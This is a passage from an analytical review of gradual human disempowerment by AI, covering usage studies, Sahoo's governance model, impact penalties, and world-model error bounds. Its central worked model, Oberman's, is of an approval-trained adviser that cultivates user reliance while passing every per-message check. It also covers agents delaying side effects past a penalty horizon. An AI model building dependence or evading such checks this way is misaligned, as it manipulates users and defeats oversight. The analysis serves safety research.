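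Conversations shifted towards high-risk topics, but the share also rose within those topics, so the shift can't be the whole explanation. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, which a new model alone would not explain. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing their troubles, or different people may have started giving feedback.

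Better models could raise the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential, even if people kept using them for advice in the same way. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 40 with such potential and 400 complaints about failed tasks. If a new model halves the complaints and the 40 stay the same, the total falls to 800 and the share rises from 4% to 5%.

Even a real increase would not show that people are losing influence over years, because the study examines each conversation separately. The same people may be handing over more decisions every month, or many new users may each be doing it once, and only the first would compound.

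The study also measures situational disempowerment, which is narrower than a loss of influence. A person can understand their situation and act on their values, yet have no effect on what their employer or government does. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. The study would probably miss a company replacing its programmers with AI agents, because it covers only consumer conversations and filters out purely technical ones. This kind of replacement is central to the economic argument.

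Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with others who use AI assistants. If those others win work because they are faster, but leave the judgment to the assistant, more and more economic and cultural work could stop reflecting human values. To test this, researchers would need to know who wins the work, which the transcripts don't show.

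### A model that gives dates

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, does put numbers on the loss. The paper describes a world that already has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, larger risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make the crises more prominent. Governments move money and analysts from prevention to emergencies, leave more decisions to AI because it is faster, and gradually lose the expertise to challenge it. The core of the model is one equation:

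$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year t, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. $U_t$ is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If AI makes all the decisions but people keep their skills in use, perhaps through exercises, capacity falls by 8% a year and 43% is left after ten years. If AI makes half the decisions, 66% is left. If AI makes all the decisions and people never use their skills, 16% is left.

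Sahoo reports that capacity reaches a point of no return after 18 years, plus or minus 3. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions, or rules that reserve attention for high-impact problems, delay this to about year 25, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about year 38.

These dates depend heavily on the yearly rate of loss, δ, for which Sahoo gives a range of 3% to 15%. At 8% a year, 22% of the original capacity is left after 18 years. If 22% were the point of no return, a rate of 3% would postpone it to year 49, and a rate of 15% would bring it forward to year 9.

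Sahoo derives the 8% yearly rate from research on other subjects, over different units of time, and nobody measured it in a government that works with AI. One cited work supposedly found that manufacturers lose 5–15% of their operational knowledge per task cycle when they outsource a function, and another that people who rely on AI lose 10–15% of a skill per month. A loss of 10% a month comes to 72% a year, and 15% comes to 86%, so the monthly figures can't support a yearly rate of 8%. The 9% rate for disuse has the same problem because it rests partly on a supposed loss of 10–20% a month.

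The cited works also probably don't all contain these numbers. For the loss of 10–20% a month, Sahoo cites a paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The title suggests that the paper is about short-term memory rather than professional skill, and that it denies such memory fades with time. Sahoo cites Leggett's *Feeding the beast* for a capability loss of 10–15% with each significant change of role, but Kulveit and colleagues describe the same work as an argument that corporate capitalism conflicts with human flourishing.

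The expression in brackets can never exceed 1, so the equation allows capacity to stay level or fall but never to recover, even if a government hires and trains more people. Sahoo nevertheless reports that a full set of reforms leads to recovery, which must come from something the equation leaves out. The model usefully illustrates how a loss could become permanent, but readers should not treat its dates as forecasts.

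### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of society's response. Kulveit and colleagues argue that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, and then to displacement and loss of influence. Jedlička points out that people interpret what is happening at each step, organize and come into conflict over it. Jedlička finds feedback in the scenario that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, so the society it describes slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

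People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. In a bank run, customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Similarly, people who expect to lose work or control could form coalitions and demand regulation long before AI has displaced many of them. Jedlička calls an abrupt social change of this kind a social singularity, because the approach of very advanced AI triggers it, even if that AI never arrives.

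People also tend to resist when they feel their freedom is being restricted, which psychologists call reactance, and countries may adopt AI at very different speeds. But some of the mechanisms Jedlička lists, such as emotional attachment to AI or dependence on systems that are costly to replace, could make the loss of influence worse. The critique is therefore a stronger reason to consider a wider range of futures than to lower estimates of the risk.

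Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. In the accompanying history, armies went from muzzle-loading firearms to nuclear weapons within about a century, and the success of the Manhattan Project helped create a lasting alliance of government, industry and science. Military rivalry, however, gave states a strong reason to keep adopting new technologies, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to drive the adoption of AI.

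It is also too strong to say that they overlook correction, since they discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and protest, and ask whether people would notice the loss and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the means of resistance could weaken too. Strikers have little leverage over an employer who doesn't need them, and a government with advanced surveillance could stop a protest before it grows. They still think that people can intervene now, but they don't estimate how strong the correction would be at each stage. Jedlička's historical analogies can't settle that either, because they serve mainly as illustrations. The disagreement is over whether opposition would grow faster than people lose the means to oppose.

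User ratings of conversations with Claude offer weak evidence about whether people notice and correct a loss of influence in their private lives. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have adopted judgments or taken actions at odds with their own values, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People seem to recognize some losses afterwards, but not those that distort their view of what happened.

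### What a long-range estimate would have to predict

A long-range estimate would need to include how fast people lose influence in each sector, how much losses in one sector add to losses in the others, how strongly people correct the losses, and the point beyond which correction fails. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of the economy, culture and the state. Each year, they lose 1 point in each sector from causes within it, plus 5% of the points already lost in each of the other two. In a more hopeful version, people also win back 20% of each sector's accumulated loss every year.

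| | Points lost per sector after 3 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no correction | 3.0 | 20 |
| Feedback only | 3.3 | 57 |
| Feedback and correction | 2.7 | 9 |

After three years, the outcomes differ by less than a point, which would be very hard to detect. After 20 years, the loss with feedback alone is more than six times the loss with feedback and correction.

The same uncertainty applies to the effect of a single decision. If a decision reduces human influence in every sector by an extra 0.01 points today, that loss grows to 0.067 points after 20 years with feedback alone, but shrinks to 0.0012 points with correction. A penalty based on the effect after 20 years would have to be about 55 times as high with feedback alone as with correction.

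These numbers assume that correction always works equally well. If it instead stopped working once each sector had lost 30 points, the loss would still normally level off at about 10 points. But if a crisis pushed the loss past 30, feedback would drive it further, and people would lose their remaining influence within about 11 years. A small decision whose effect would normally fade could cause this collapse if it pushed the loss over the limit. To set the right penalty for that decision, an agent would have to know the limit and how close society already is to it.

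## Why a check on each episode can miss a loss that compounds

Suppose an AI agent manages a person's correspondence and appointments in weekly episodes. Each week it settles a few small matters that the person used to settle, which removes 0.1% of the person's remaining influence. After ten years, or 520 episodes, the person has about 59% of their original influence left ($0.999^{520} \approx 0.59$).

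Suppose also that an impact penalty measures each week's loss perfectly. At the default settings of Turner and colleagues, with λ at 0.67 and a task reward of 1, the penalty is 0.00067 a week, so the agent gets 0.99933 instead of 1. The agent would choose an equally quick way to do the job without taking anything over, if it had one, because even a tiny penalty breaks a tie. But at their discount factor of 0.996, finishing one step later reduces the reward by 0.004, about six times the penalty, so the agent would not take even one extra step to ask the person first.

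When a penalty is proportional to the loss and counts all of it, many small losses bring about the same total penalty as one large loss, so dividing the loss into small pieces isn't what makes the penalty so weak. The 520 weekly penalties add up to 0.35, against a total task reward of 520. If the agent removed the same 41% of influence in a single week, the penalty would be 0.27, and the agent would still earn 0.73 for the task.

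### Four ways for the penalty to stay small

The penalty often doesn't count all of the loss. The person might lose the influence three months after the episode, for example because their contacts gradually get used to writing to the agent instead. A penalty that covers only the week of the episode is then 0. Extending the horizon past three months brings it back to 0.00067.

An agent can still gain by delaying its effects until after the horizon, though, wherever the horizon is set. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the online post that introduced attainable utility preservation, calls this impact shunting and suggests penalizing any action that, according to the agent's own model, does not bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. This rule could penalize building a device whose only purpose is to delay side effects, but it would miss the weekly losses, because settling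 a matter without asking the person does help the agent finish its job.

Discounting can shrink the penalty even with an infinite horizon. With daily steps and γ = 0.996, the penalty for a permanent loss that begins a year after the episode falls to 0.00016. A lower discount rate (γ closer to 1) would raise it.

A baseline that restarts every week causes a different problem. In week 520, the penalty compares the agent's effect with the influence the person had at the start of that week, so the deviation is again 0.1%, although the person has lost 41% since the agent began. If the reference point stayed fixed at the original level, the deviation would be 41% and the penalty 0.27. The penalty would then reflect the accumulated loss, but this change by itself would hardly affect what the agent does, because holding back this week can't undo the previous 519 weeks and would lower the penalty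 by only 0.0004.

A fixed reference point also has the same problem as the starting-state baseline, because it would not distinguish someone who deliberately hands over a chore from someone who has lost control of it.

The same kind of restart can happen between plans. In an example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, each press of a button has some impact and might produce a reward. An agent that counts only the impact of future actions never plans more than five presses at a time, but after five presses without a reward, it can plan five more. The post therefore has the agent count its past impacts in each new plan, and resets the total to zero only at the end of a long period.

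Even a penalty with none of these faults can be too low to matter. In the weekly example, it exceeds the task reward only if λ is above 1,000. A λ above 4 would make one extra step worthwhile, but the gridworld agents of Turner and colleagues stopped finishing their tasks when λ was above 1. Adding up the penalties over ten years does not help, because the task reward accumulates too, and the penalty stays at about 0.07% of the reward from the first week to the 520th.

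The comparison changes if, past some threshold, people can no longer recover what they have lost. A proportional penalty is no higher for the loss that crosses this threshold than for any other loss of the same size, but a limit on the total loss could stop the agent before it crosses the threshold. With a fixed reference point and a limit of 10%, for example, the agent would have to stop in week 106, after about two years.

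A limit on each week's loss is a poor substitute, because nobody can choose a safe one without knowing how many weeks there will be. A weekly limit of 1% would never stop the agent in the example, and it would let another agent remove 99.5% of a person's influence in ten years. To ensure people keep 90% of their influence for ten years, the weekly limit would have to be 0.02%, and for fifty years it would have to be 0.004%.

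### An adviser that people learn to follow

The weekly example assumes the 0.1% loss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) derives a loss of human influence from the reward of an AI system that can only give advice. Researchers have long discussed such systems, often called oracles, as a comparatively safe design because people can ignore their advice. Oberman objects that people can ignore the advice in any single exchange, but their habit of following it changes over the whole relationship.

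The paper gives driving directions as an everyday example. Someone starts asking an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later they follow the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone. Their goals have not changed, and no single set of directions did any harm.

In the model, a person and an adviser interact in rounds. The influence coefficient ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. At ε = 0 the person ignores the adviser, and at ε = 1 the adviser in effect acts through the person. In between, the person does what the message recommends with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round, ε changes to

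$$\varepsilon' = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

Reliance fades at rate δ, and η measures how strongly the latest message builds it up. η is high for flattering or engaging messages and 0 for a plain answer. The factor 1−ε is the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice. This share shrinks as reliance grows, so each further message adds less. If δ is 0 and every message has an η of 0.01, reliance rises from 0 to 1% after one message and to 63% after a hundred. If reliance also fades, it levels off at η/(η+δ), which is 50% when the two rates are equal.

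Oberman measures a person's power by what they can still secure for themselves in the worst case, whatever the adviser says. If an adviser always recommended what the person was about to do anyway, no outcome would change, but the person's guarantee would still shrink as ε grew, because they could no longer resist if the advice changed. A check on outcomes alone would miss this loss. The full index of disempowerment therefore credits a helpful adviser for good results but records the lost guarantee separately.

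The guarantee can never rise with ε as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done. Without that condition, more reliance could handicap the adviser. Suppose its goal is for people to do A, but it can only recommend B. Each additional person who obeys then moves the result away from that goal. A chatbot that can produce any text easily meets the condition.

### When building reliance pays

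In each round, the adviser chooses between answering and cultivating. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message is slightly less useful but makes the person more reliant. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which depends on the message and on the reliance that already exists:

$$r = q + \alpha\varepsilon$$

Here q is the approval that the message gets for its content. A cultivating message gets c less approval than an answer. The term αε is the extra approval from a user who already defers to the adviser and so questions the same answer less. Cultivating therefore lowers approval in the current round but raises it in every later one.

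In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade. The first cultivating message costs 0.1 in approval and raises reliance by 0.01, which earns 0.01 in each later round. Without discounting, it would take ten later rounds to recover the cost. With discounting, it takes longer, and an impatient adviser never recovers it. Over an unlimited future, the return is αηγ/(1−γ), which exceeds c only if γ is above about 0.909. When reliance fades at rate δ, the general threshold is

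$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

At γ = 0.95, the first cultivating message gains the adviser 0.19 and loses it 0.1, so a patient adviser cultivates reliance. It does this at the start of the relationship, when there is the most reliance left to gain and the gain lasts longest. Once reliance reaches about 47%, another cultivating message would lose more than it gains, so the adviser only answers from then on. This does little to protect the person, because their reliance stays at that level.

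If the relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds and reliance then returns to 0, the investment has less time to pay off. Oberman calculates the session length above which it becomes profitable:

$$\tau^* = 1 + \frac{\ln \hat{\varepsilon}}{\ln \gamma}$$

Here $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the level at which the patient adviser would stop, 0.474 in the example, so $\tau^*$ is about 15.6 rounds. A cultivating message in the first round returns 0.097 in a 15-round session, just under its cost of 0.1, and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The optimal adviser therefore cultivates in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

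The incentive switches on abruptly, but its effect grows slowly. The same formulas give these results for longer sessions, always with γ = 0.95:

| Rounds in a session | Cultivating messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The reward formula is the same in every row. Oberman concludes that evaluators should treat memory and the length of a relationship as seriously as the model's tendencies. Evaluators who test in short sessions could see an adviser that only answers questions, even though an adviser trained on the same approval over long relationships would cultivate the people it advises.

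The result applies to an adviser with the best possible policy for its deployment. It does not imply that a chatbot trained on short conversations would start to cultivate once its operator gave it a long memory. That would take further training in which approval from later sessions counted towards the reward.

### Why every message passes

A designer might try to keep such an adviser safe by checking each message. Oberman analyses a procedure in which somebody verifies at deployment that reliance is low, and a check then allows each message to shift the person's behaviour by at most the current value of ε. The shift is the largest change in the probability of any event, compared with the person acting alone.

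Let $J_0$ be the probabilities of what the person does, and of what follows, when they act alone, and $J_m$ the same probabilities when they obey message m. With reliance ε, the actual probabilities are a mixture of the two, and the difference from acting alone is

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,J_0 + \varepsilon\,J_m\right] - J_0 = \varepsilon\,(J_m - J_0)$$

The probability of any event differs by at most 1 between $J_m$ and $J_0$, so the shift is never larger than ε. When reliance is 2%, a message can shift behaviour by at most 2 percentage points, which is also the most the check allows. When reliance is 40%, both limits are 40 points. Every message therefore passes, whatever it contains, while ε keeps rising.

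The fault resembles that of a baseline that restarts every week, because the allowance rises with the quantity it is supposed to limit. A fixed allowance works better in the worked example, where both answers and cultivating messages recommend something the person would not have done alone. The shift then equals ε, so an allowance of 5 points would stop the adviser's usual messages after six cultivating ones. But an adviser can also build reliance by recommending what the person already intended to do. Such a message shifts nothing, so even the strictest limit on the shift per message will not catch it.

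*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable, but the consequences depend on the order of the exchanges and the person's circumstances, which a reviewer who reads one reply at a time doesn't see.

Oberman also proves that no interpretation of the initial check would solve the problem. Suppose a regulator certifies that a person currently ignores the adviser, and therefore promises that the person will never lose more than 90% of what they could guarantee for themselves. In the worked example, the share of the guarantee lost equals ε. The optimal adviser raises ε past 90% for any γ above about 0.990, and past 99% for any γ above about 0.999. For any starting level of reliance and promised limit below 100%, some adviser is patient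 enough to break the promise while every message passes.

A certificate that ignores the deployment horizon therefore can't guarantee anything better than the worst possible loss, though Oberman does not claim that the loss will be large in every deployment. In the worked example, a certificate that also specified γ could give a real limit. At γ = 0.95, reliance would stop at about 47%.

Even a small, constant influence can cause a large loss over a long horizon. If advice can redirect at most 5% of a person's behaviour at each step (ε = 0.05) and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the general bound $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ allows a total loss of up to 5 out of a possible 10. The horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is squared in this bound because the redirections accumulate over time and each one can put everything that follows at risk.

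### What a cap or a reset can do

Two remedies come with guarantees in Oberman's model. A cap keeps ε below a fixed level at all times, through a mechanism the conversation cannot change. A reset returns ε to a low level after a set number of rounds.

A cap limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose. In the worked example, a cap of 5% means that the person can always secure at least 95% of what they could secure alone. In other environments the assurance may be much weaker, because the general bound rules out a complete loss only when the cap is smaller than 1−γ. At γ = 0.95, a cap of 5% is already too high. With daily decisions and an effective horizon of nearly seven years, the cap would have to be below 0.04%. The bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

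An adviser under a cap usually still has a reason to cultivate until it reaches the cap, and the cap does not undo past steering. Oberman illustrates this with a world that is in either a good state or a permanent bad one. The adviser always steers towards the bad state, while a person who acts alone stays in the good one. With a cap of 0.1%, the world has a 59% chance of still being in the good state after 520 rounds, even though the adviser satisfies the cap in every round. This matches the weekly example, with a probability in place of a share of influence.

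Discounting can hide this loss. With γ = 0.95, the expected loss in the two-state world is less than 2% of the total value when calculated on the day of deployment, because most of the loss comes so late that it has almost no weight. The same calculation after 520 rounds has a 41% chance that everything from then on is lost. Oberman proves that a cap limits the loss calculated at deployment but does not limit the loss from past steering when it is calculated later.

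If sessions are no longer than $\tau^*$, a reset removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, because the session ends before the adviser can recover the approval it loses by doing so. In the worked example, the adviser could build up 13% reliance within 15 rounds, but it would lose approval overall. The reset doesn't directly limit influence within a session, so an adviser with some other reason to cultivate reliance could still do so. A trusting user might also start every session with high reliance.

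Resets don't undo past steering either. In the two-state world, suppose an adviser steers towards the bad state in every round, and its messages also build reliance with an η of 0.01. Even if each session starts with no reliance, the adviser has at least a 1% chance per session of causing the permanent change. After 520 weekly sessions, the chance that the world is still in the good state is at most about 0.5%.

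It is also unclear how anyone would carry out a reset. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but ε is a property of the person's behaviour. A new training episode in a gridworld resets the whole environment, whereas a new chat session mostly resets the software. Deleting an assistant's record of past conversations may make its advice less personal, but it is unlikely to make someone who has stopped checking directions start again. If their reliance carries over into the next session, so does the benefit of cultivating it, and an adviser whose reward covers several sessions again has an incentive to do so.

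Both remedies have drawbacks. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset takes away the continuity that makes an assistant useful for long projects or for people with complicated histories.

### Skills lost through disuse

Oberman's index compares the person with a fixed version of themselves acting alone, but people who stop doing something often get worse at it. A reset would return such a person to their own judgment after it had deteriorated. This can happen even if the adviser has no incentive to cultivate reliance, since good answers may be enough to make people stop practising.

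*The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a case in which endoscopists worked with AI assistance for 12 weeks. When the AI was removed, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) was 21% lower than before. The paper models skill loss by assuming that learning requires some existing ability, that it also requires practice, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, people keep their skills while the AI's capability is below about 0.85 on the model's scale. Above that level, they become dependent, and the change is abrupt and hard to reverse.

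*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes how skill and reliance on AI change together. People decide how much to rely on AI partly by how well it performs. Their reliance determines how much they practice, which affects their future skill. Small initial differences can then lead one person to keep the skill and another to lose it, even though a check in the first few weeks would have shown almost no difference between them.

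Both models are theoretical, and the figure of 0.85 was not measured on any real AI system. But they show a weakness in any check that uses a person's present ability as its baseline. As the person's skill declines, the baseline falls with it, so the help appears more valuable each week and the check never counts the lost skill. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it requires a record of what the person could do before they started using the AI. It also doesn't account for changes in ability that practice or ageing would have caused anyway.

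### Assumptions behind the threshold

To use the 15-round result, a designer would need to know α, c, η and δ, none of which Oberman estimates from data. The threshold is sensitive to all four. If a cultivating message built reliance ten times as fast, with η = 0.1, cultivating would be worthwhile even in three-round sessions. If reliance faded by 10% per round and the example's other numbers stayed the same, cultivating would never be worthwhile, however patient the adviser was.

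The value of resets depends most on c, the approval the adviser loses by sending a cultivating message. If c is 0, the patience threshold falls to 0 and the adviser has a reason to cultivate in any session with a later round in which to benefit. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave favourable ratings to Claude conversations with potential for disempowerment. This suggests that c may be small or zero, although ratings of whole conversations don't isolate how a single flattering message affects approval.

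The extra approval from reliant users, α, is also an assumption. If α were 0, the adviser would gain nothing from reliance and would never cultivate it. People who depend on an assistant might rate it more generously, but they might also become more demanding or use it without rating it.

The model represents a person's compliance with one number, ε. But someone may follow an assistant's directions without question and ignore its views on money, and they may rely on it more when they are tired. The quality of the advice has no effect on ε, so people in the model never become more careful after a bad answer. The model also excludes people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who hears a recommended detour, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Some questions about such people remain open, including whether what they can guarantee falls steadily as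 ε rises.

The formula for when the adviser stops cultivating is exact only if reliance doesn't fade. For fading reliance, Oberman computed the best policy at four sets of parameter values. In each case the adviser either stopped cultivating earlier than the formula gives, or cultivated forever while reliance settled below 100%. With η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, for instance, reliance settled at two thirds.

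The model also has only one adviser and one person, and the person's goals never change. Oberman presents the guarantees as applying to a single relationship. Most of the processes that Kulveit and colleagues describe involve many firms, officials and AI systems that affect one another, and some would change what people want. A cap also has to come from outside the relationship between adviser and person, and in a whole society the people who set and enforce it may take advice from the same AI systems.

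## How prediction error grows with the horizon

In the case of the agent that handled someone's correspondence, the weekly penalty was too small even though it measured each week's loss perfectly. To count losses that arrive years after an episode, an agent would have to predict them with a world model, and learned models make mistakes. A few results from reinforcement learning theory give a rough idea of how accurate the model would have to be.

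### From one step to many

Suppose a model predicts whether people will still be able to overrule a piece of purchasing software tomorrow. It assigns a probability to each possible next state, and these probabilities may differ from the true ones. A common measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the model's probability and the true probability for any event. If the model assigns 32% to an event whose true probability is 30%, and its error is no larger for any other event, the distance is 0.02. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the model assigns zero probability to everything that can happen.

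Let ε be the largest one-step distance for any state and action. (This ε is unrelated to the influence coefficient in Oberman's model.) After one step, the prediction is off by at most ε, and the second step starts from that prediction. Applying the same transition rule to two sets of probabilities can't move them further apart, so the first error doesn't grow, and the model's error in the second step adds at most another ε. Each later step also adds at most ε, so after k steps the prediction is off by at most kε.

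At ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1.825 after 1,825 steps, or five years of daily predictions. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the second limit rules nothing out. Lobel and Parr (2024) avoid this in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking the overlap, the share of probability that the prediction and the truth have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of the overlap, so the total variation after k steps is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. At ε = 0.001, this is 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.84 after 1,825.

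A small daily prediction error can grow into a large one over a long horizon. Suppose people will always be able to overrule the software, but the model includes a 0.1% chance each day that they permanently lose this ability. After five years, the model's predicted chance that they still have it is 16%, when the true chance is 100%. The daily errors add up because the model includes no chance of recovery. If it also included a 1% chance each day that people regain a lost ability, the error would level off at about 9 percentage points. Mistakes about permanent losses are therefore especially damaging over long horizons.

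### The simulation lemma

Attainable utility adds up rewards over the whole future, so its errors add up too. Assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If the predicted state probabilities at step k are off by at most kε, the expected reward at that step is also off by at most kε, and discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^k$. Adding up all the steps gives a limit on the error in the total value V:

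$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k k\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The simulation lemma's limit on prediction error grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. It grows this fast because a longer horizon adds steps and the model predicts later steps less accurately. Making the horizon ten times as long raises the limit about a hundredfold.

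Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They worked out how accurate each of a model's transition probabilities must be for its T-step totals to be nearly right. Doubling T cuts the permitted error to a quarter or less, so an agent that learns the probabilities by trying each action in each state needs at least 16 times as many tries. This much accuracy and data is sufficient for the guarantee, but an agent might manage with less. The requirements also depend on the number of distinct states, which would be enormous for a society. Later versions drop that dependence, though their constants differ. For example, *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has twice the constant above, but applies it to the average one-step error along the agent's path in the model instead of the largest error anywhere.

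The lemma becomes useless when ε is large compared with 1−γ, because its error bound then exceeds the whole value. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument gives a tighter bound. The table shows both bounds as a share of the highest possible value.

| One-step error ε | γ = 0.996 (250 steps): lemma | Tighter limit | γ = 0.9996 (2,500 steps): lemma | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 25% | 20% |
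| 0.001 | 25% | 20% | 250% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 249% | 71% | 2,499% | 96% |

Lobel and Parr constructed a two-state world, much like the software example, in which the error exactly equals the tighter limit, so no general limit can be lower. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their work to argue that progress has to come from training models differently, because better mathematics can't remove the dependence on the horizon.

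Errors in the reward matter much less. If the model predicts the future correctly but its reward estimate is off by 0.001 at every step, the total is off by at most 0.1% of its highest possible value, whatever the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes the same contrast. For an impact penalty whose reward is a measure of influence, a slightly inaccurate measure would matter far less than a slightly inaccurate model of how influence changes.

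### When a system amplifies errors

Total variation is a poor measure of error in predicting quantities. If unemployment will be exactly 5% and a model predicts exactly 5.01%, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if it had predicted 50%. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a deterministic model, which predicts a single next state, this is the distance between the predicted state and the actual one.

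Let Δ be the largest one-step error, and let L be the sensitivity, meaning the most by which a single step can multiply the distance between two states. After one step, the prediction is off by at most Δ. The second step multiplies that error by at most L and adds a new error of at most Δ, which makes Δ(1 + L). After k steps, the limit is

$$\Delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

The limit holds for the sensitivity of either the model or the real system, so the smaller of the two applies. If the model is deterministic and linear, the error can reach this limit.

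After 1,825 daily steps, or five years, the limit on the error is 10Δ for L = 0.9, 1,825Δ for L = 1, and about 7.7 billion Δ for L = 1.01. Suppose that people's influence runs from 0 to 100 points and the model is off by at most 0.001 points a day. After five years, the error is at most 0.01 points with L = 0.9 and 1.8 points with L = 1. With L = 1.01, the limit passes 100 points after 695 days, so it no longer rules out any prediction. Discounting at γ = 0.996 doesn't help with L = 1.01, because the limit grows by at least 1% a day while the error's weight shrinks by only 0.4%.

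A sensitivity of 1.01 per day is probably too high for most of society, because it would multiply a small difference by 38 in a year. In the earlier three-sector example, feedback made an equal loss in every sector grow by 10% a year, which corresponds to a sensitivity L of about 1.00026 per day. The limit on the prediction error is then about 2,300Δ after five years and 22,000Δ after twenty. If people also win back 20% of their accumulated losses every year, the limit after twenty years is only about 3,000Δ. The strength of that correction affects both the accuracy of the forecast and the size of the loss.

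The sensitivity limit can also be far higher than the actual error. Asadi and colleagues describe a gridworld with L = 2, since two robots on neighbouring squares can end up two squares apart if a wall blocks one of them. The formula gives an error limit of about a million Δ after 20 steps, although the robots can never be further apart than the grid's width and height allow.

### A 1% shift after five years

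Impact is the difference between two rollouts, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't. Suppose an agent's decision lowers the chance that people will be able to overrule the software in five years by one percentage point. With daily steps and an error of up to ε per step, the model could be off by 1,825ε in each rollout. If the two errors are in opposite directions, the estimated impact could be off by 3,650ε. For this possible error to be smaller than the one-point effect, ε must be below about 0.0000027.

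An error of that size could hide a daily chance of 0.0000027 that people permanently lose the ability to overrule the software. At that rate, the loss would take an average of about 365,000 days, or 1,000 years, to happen. Someone watching a single country for five years would almost certainly see no sign of it. Watching 200 countries would cut the average wait to five years, but only if the chance were the same in all of them.

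With one-year steps, the model would make only five predictions, so the permitted error would rise to 0.001 per step. But each prediction would have to cover a whole year of events, so the task may not be any easier.

A lower discount factor doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the weight of distant losses more than it reduces the possible error in the estimated value. If a decision permanently lowers people's chance of being able to overrule the software by one percentage point, starting in five years, a penalty with γ = 0.996 can reliably detect the loss only if ε is below about 0.000000013. The requirement is loosest when the effective horizon is also about five years, and even then ε must be below about 0.000001.

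### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

These limits assume that the errors in the two rollouts are as large as possible and point in opposite directions. But both rollouts come from the same model, so they share many of its mistakes. Suppose the model predicts that people will lose 2 points of influence a year for reasons unrelated to the agent, when the true figure is 1. After five years, both rollouts are 5 points too low, but the difference between them, which measures the agent's impact, is still correct.

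An error in modeling how losses spread doesn't cancel out. In the example with three sectors and feedback, if a decision makes people lose 1 point of influence in every sector today, the loss grows to 1.6 points after five years and 6.7 after twenty. A model without feedback predicts a loss of 1 point at both horizons, so the penalty would be about 38% too low at five years and 85% too low at twenty. The worst-case limits are still too pessimistic here. The error is proportional to the impact, so it doesn't hide small effects, and a penalty that is 38% too low could still discourage a harmful decision if λ were high enough.

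Some prediction errors make harmful actions look harmless even though both rollouts share them. The earlier model gives people a 0.1% chance each day of permanently losing the ability to overrule the software, when they would actually keep it. Suppose the agent's decision has a 1% chance of removing this ability at once. The true impact after five years is one percentage point. In the model, people have only a 16% chance of keeping the ability that long even without the decision, so the decision appears to lower that chance by just 0.16 points. This error reduces the penalty by a factor of about six, because the model treats most of the loss as something that would have happened anyway.

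Thresholds can have a similar effect. In the version of the three-sector example where correction stops working once each sector has lost 30 points, suppose people have lost 29.9 points and a decision would take away another 0.2. If the model estimates the existing loss at 28, both of its rollouts stay below the threshold and the predicted effect of the decision fades, but the decision actually pushes the loss past 30 and correction stops working.

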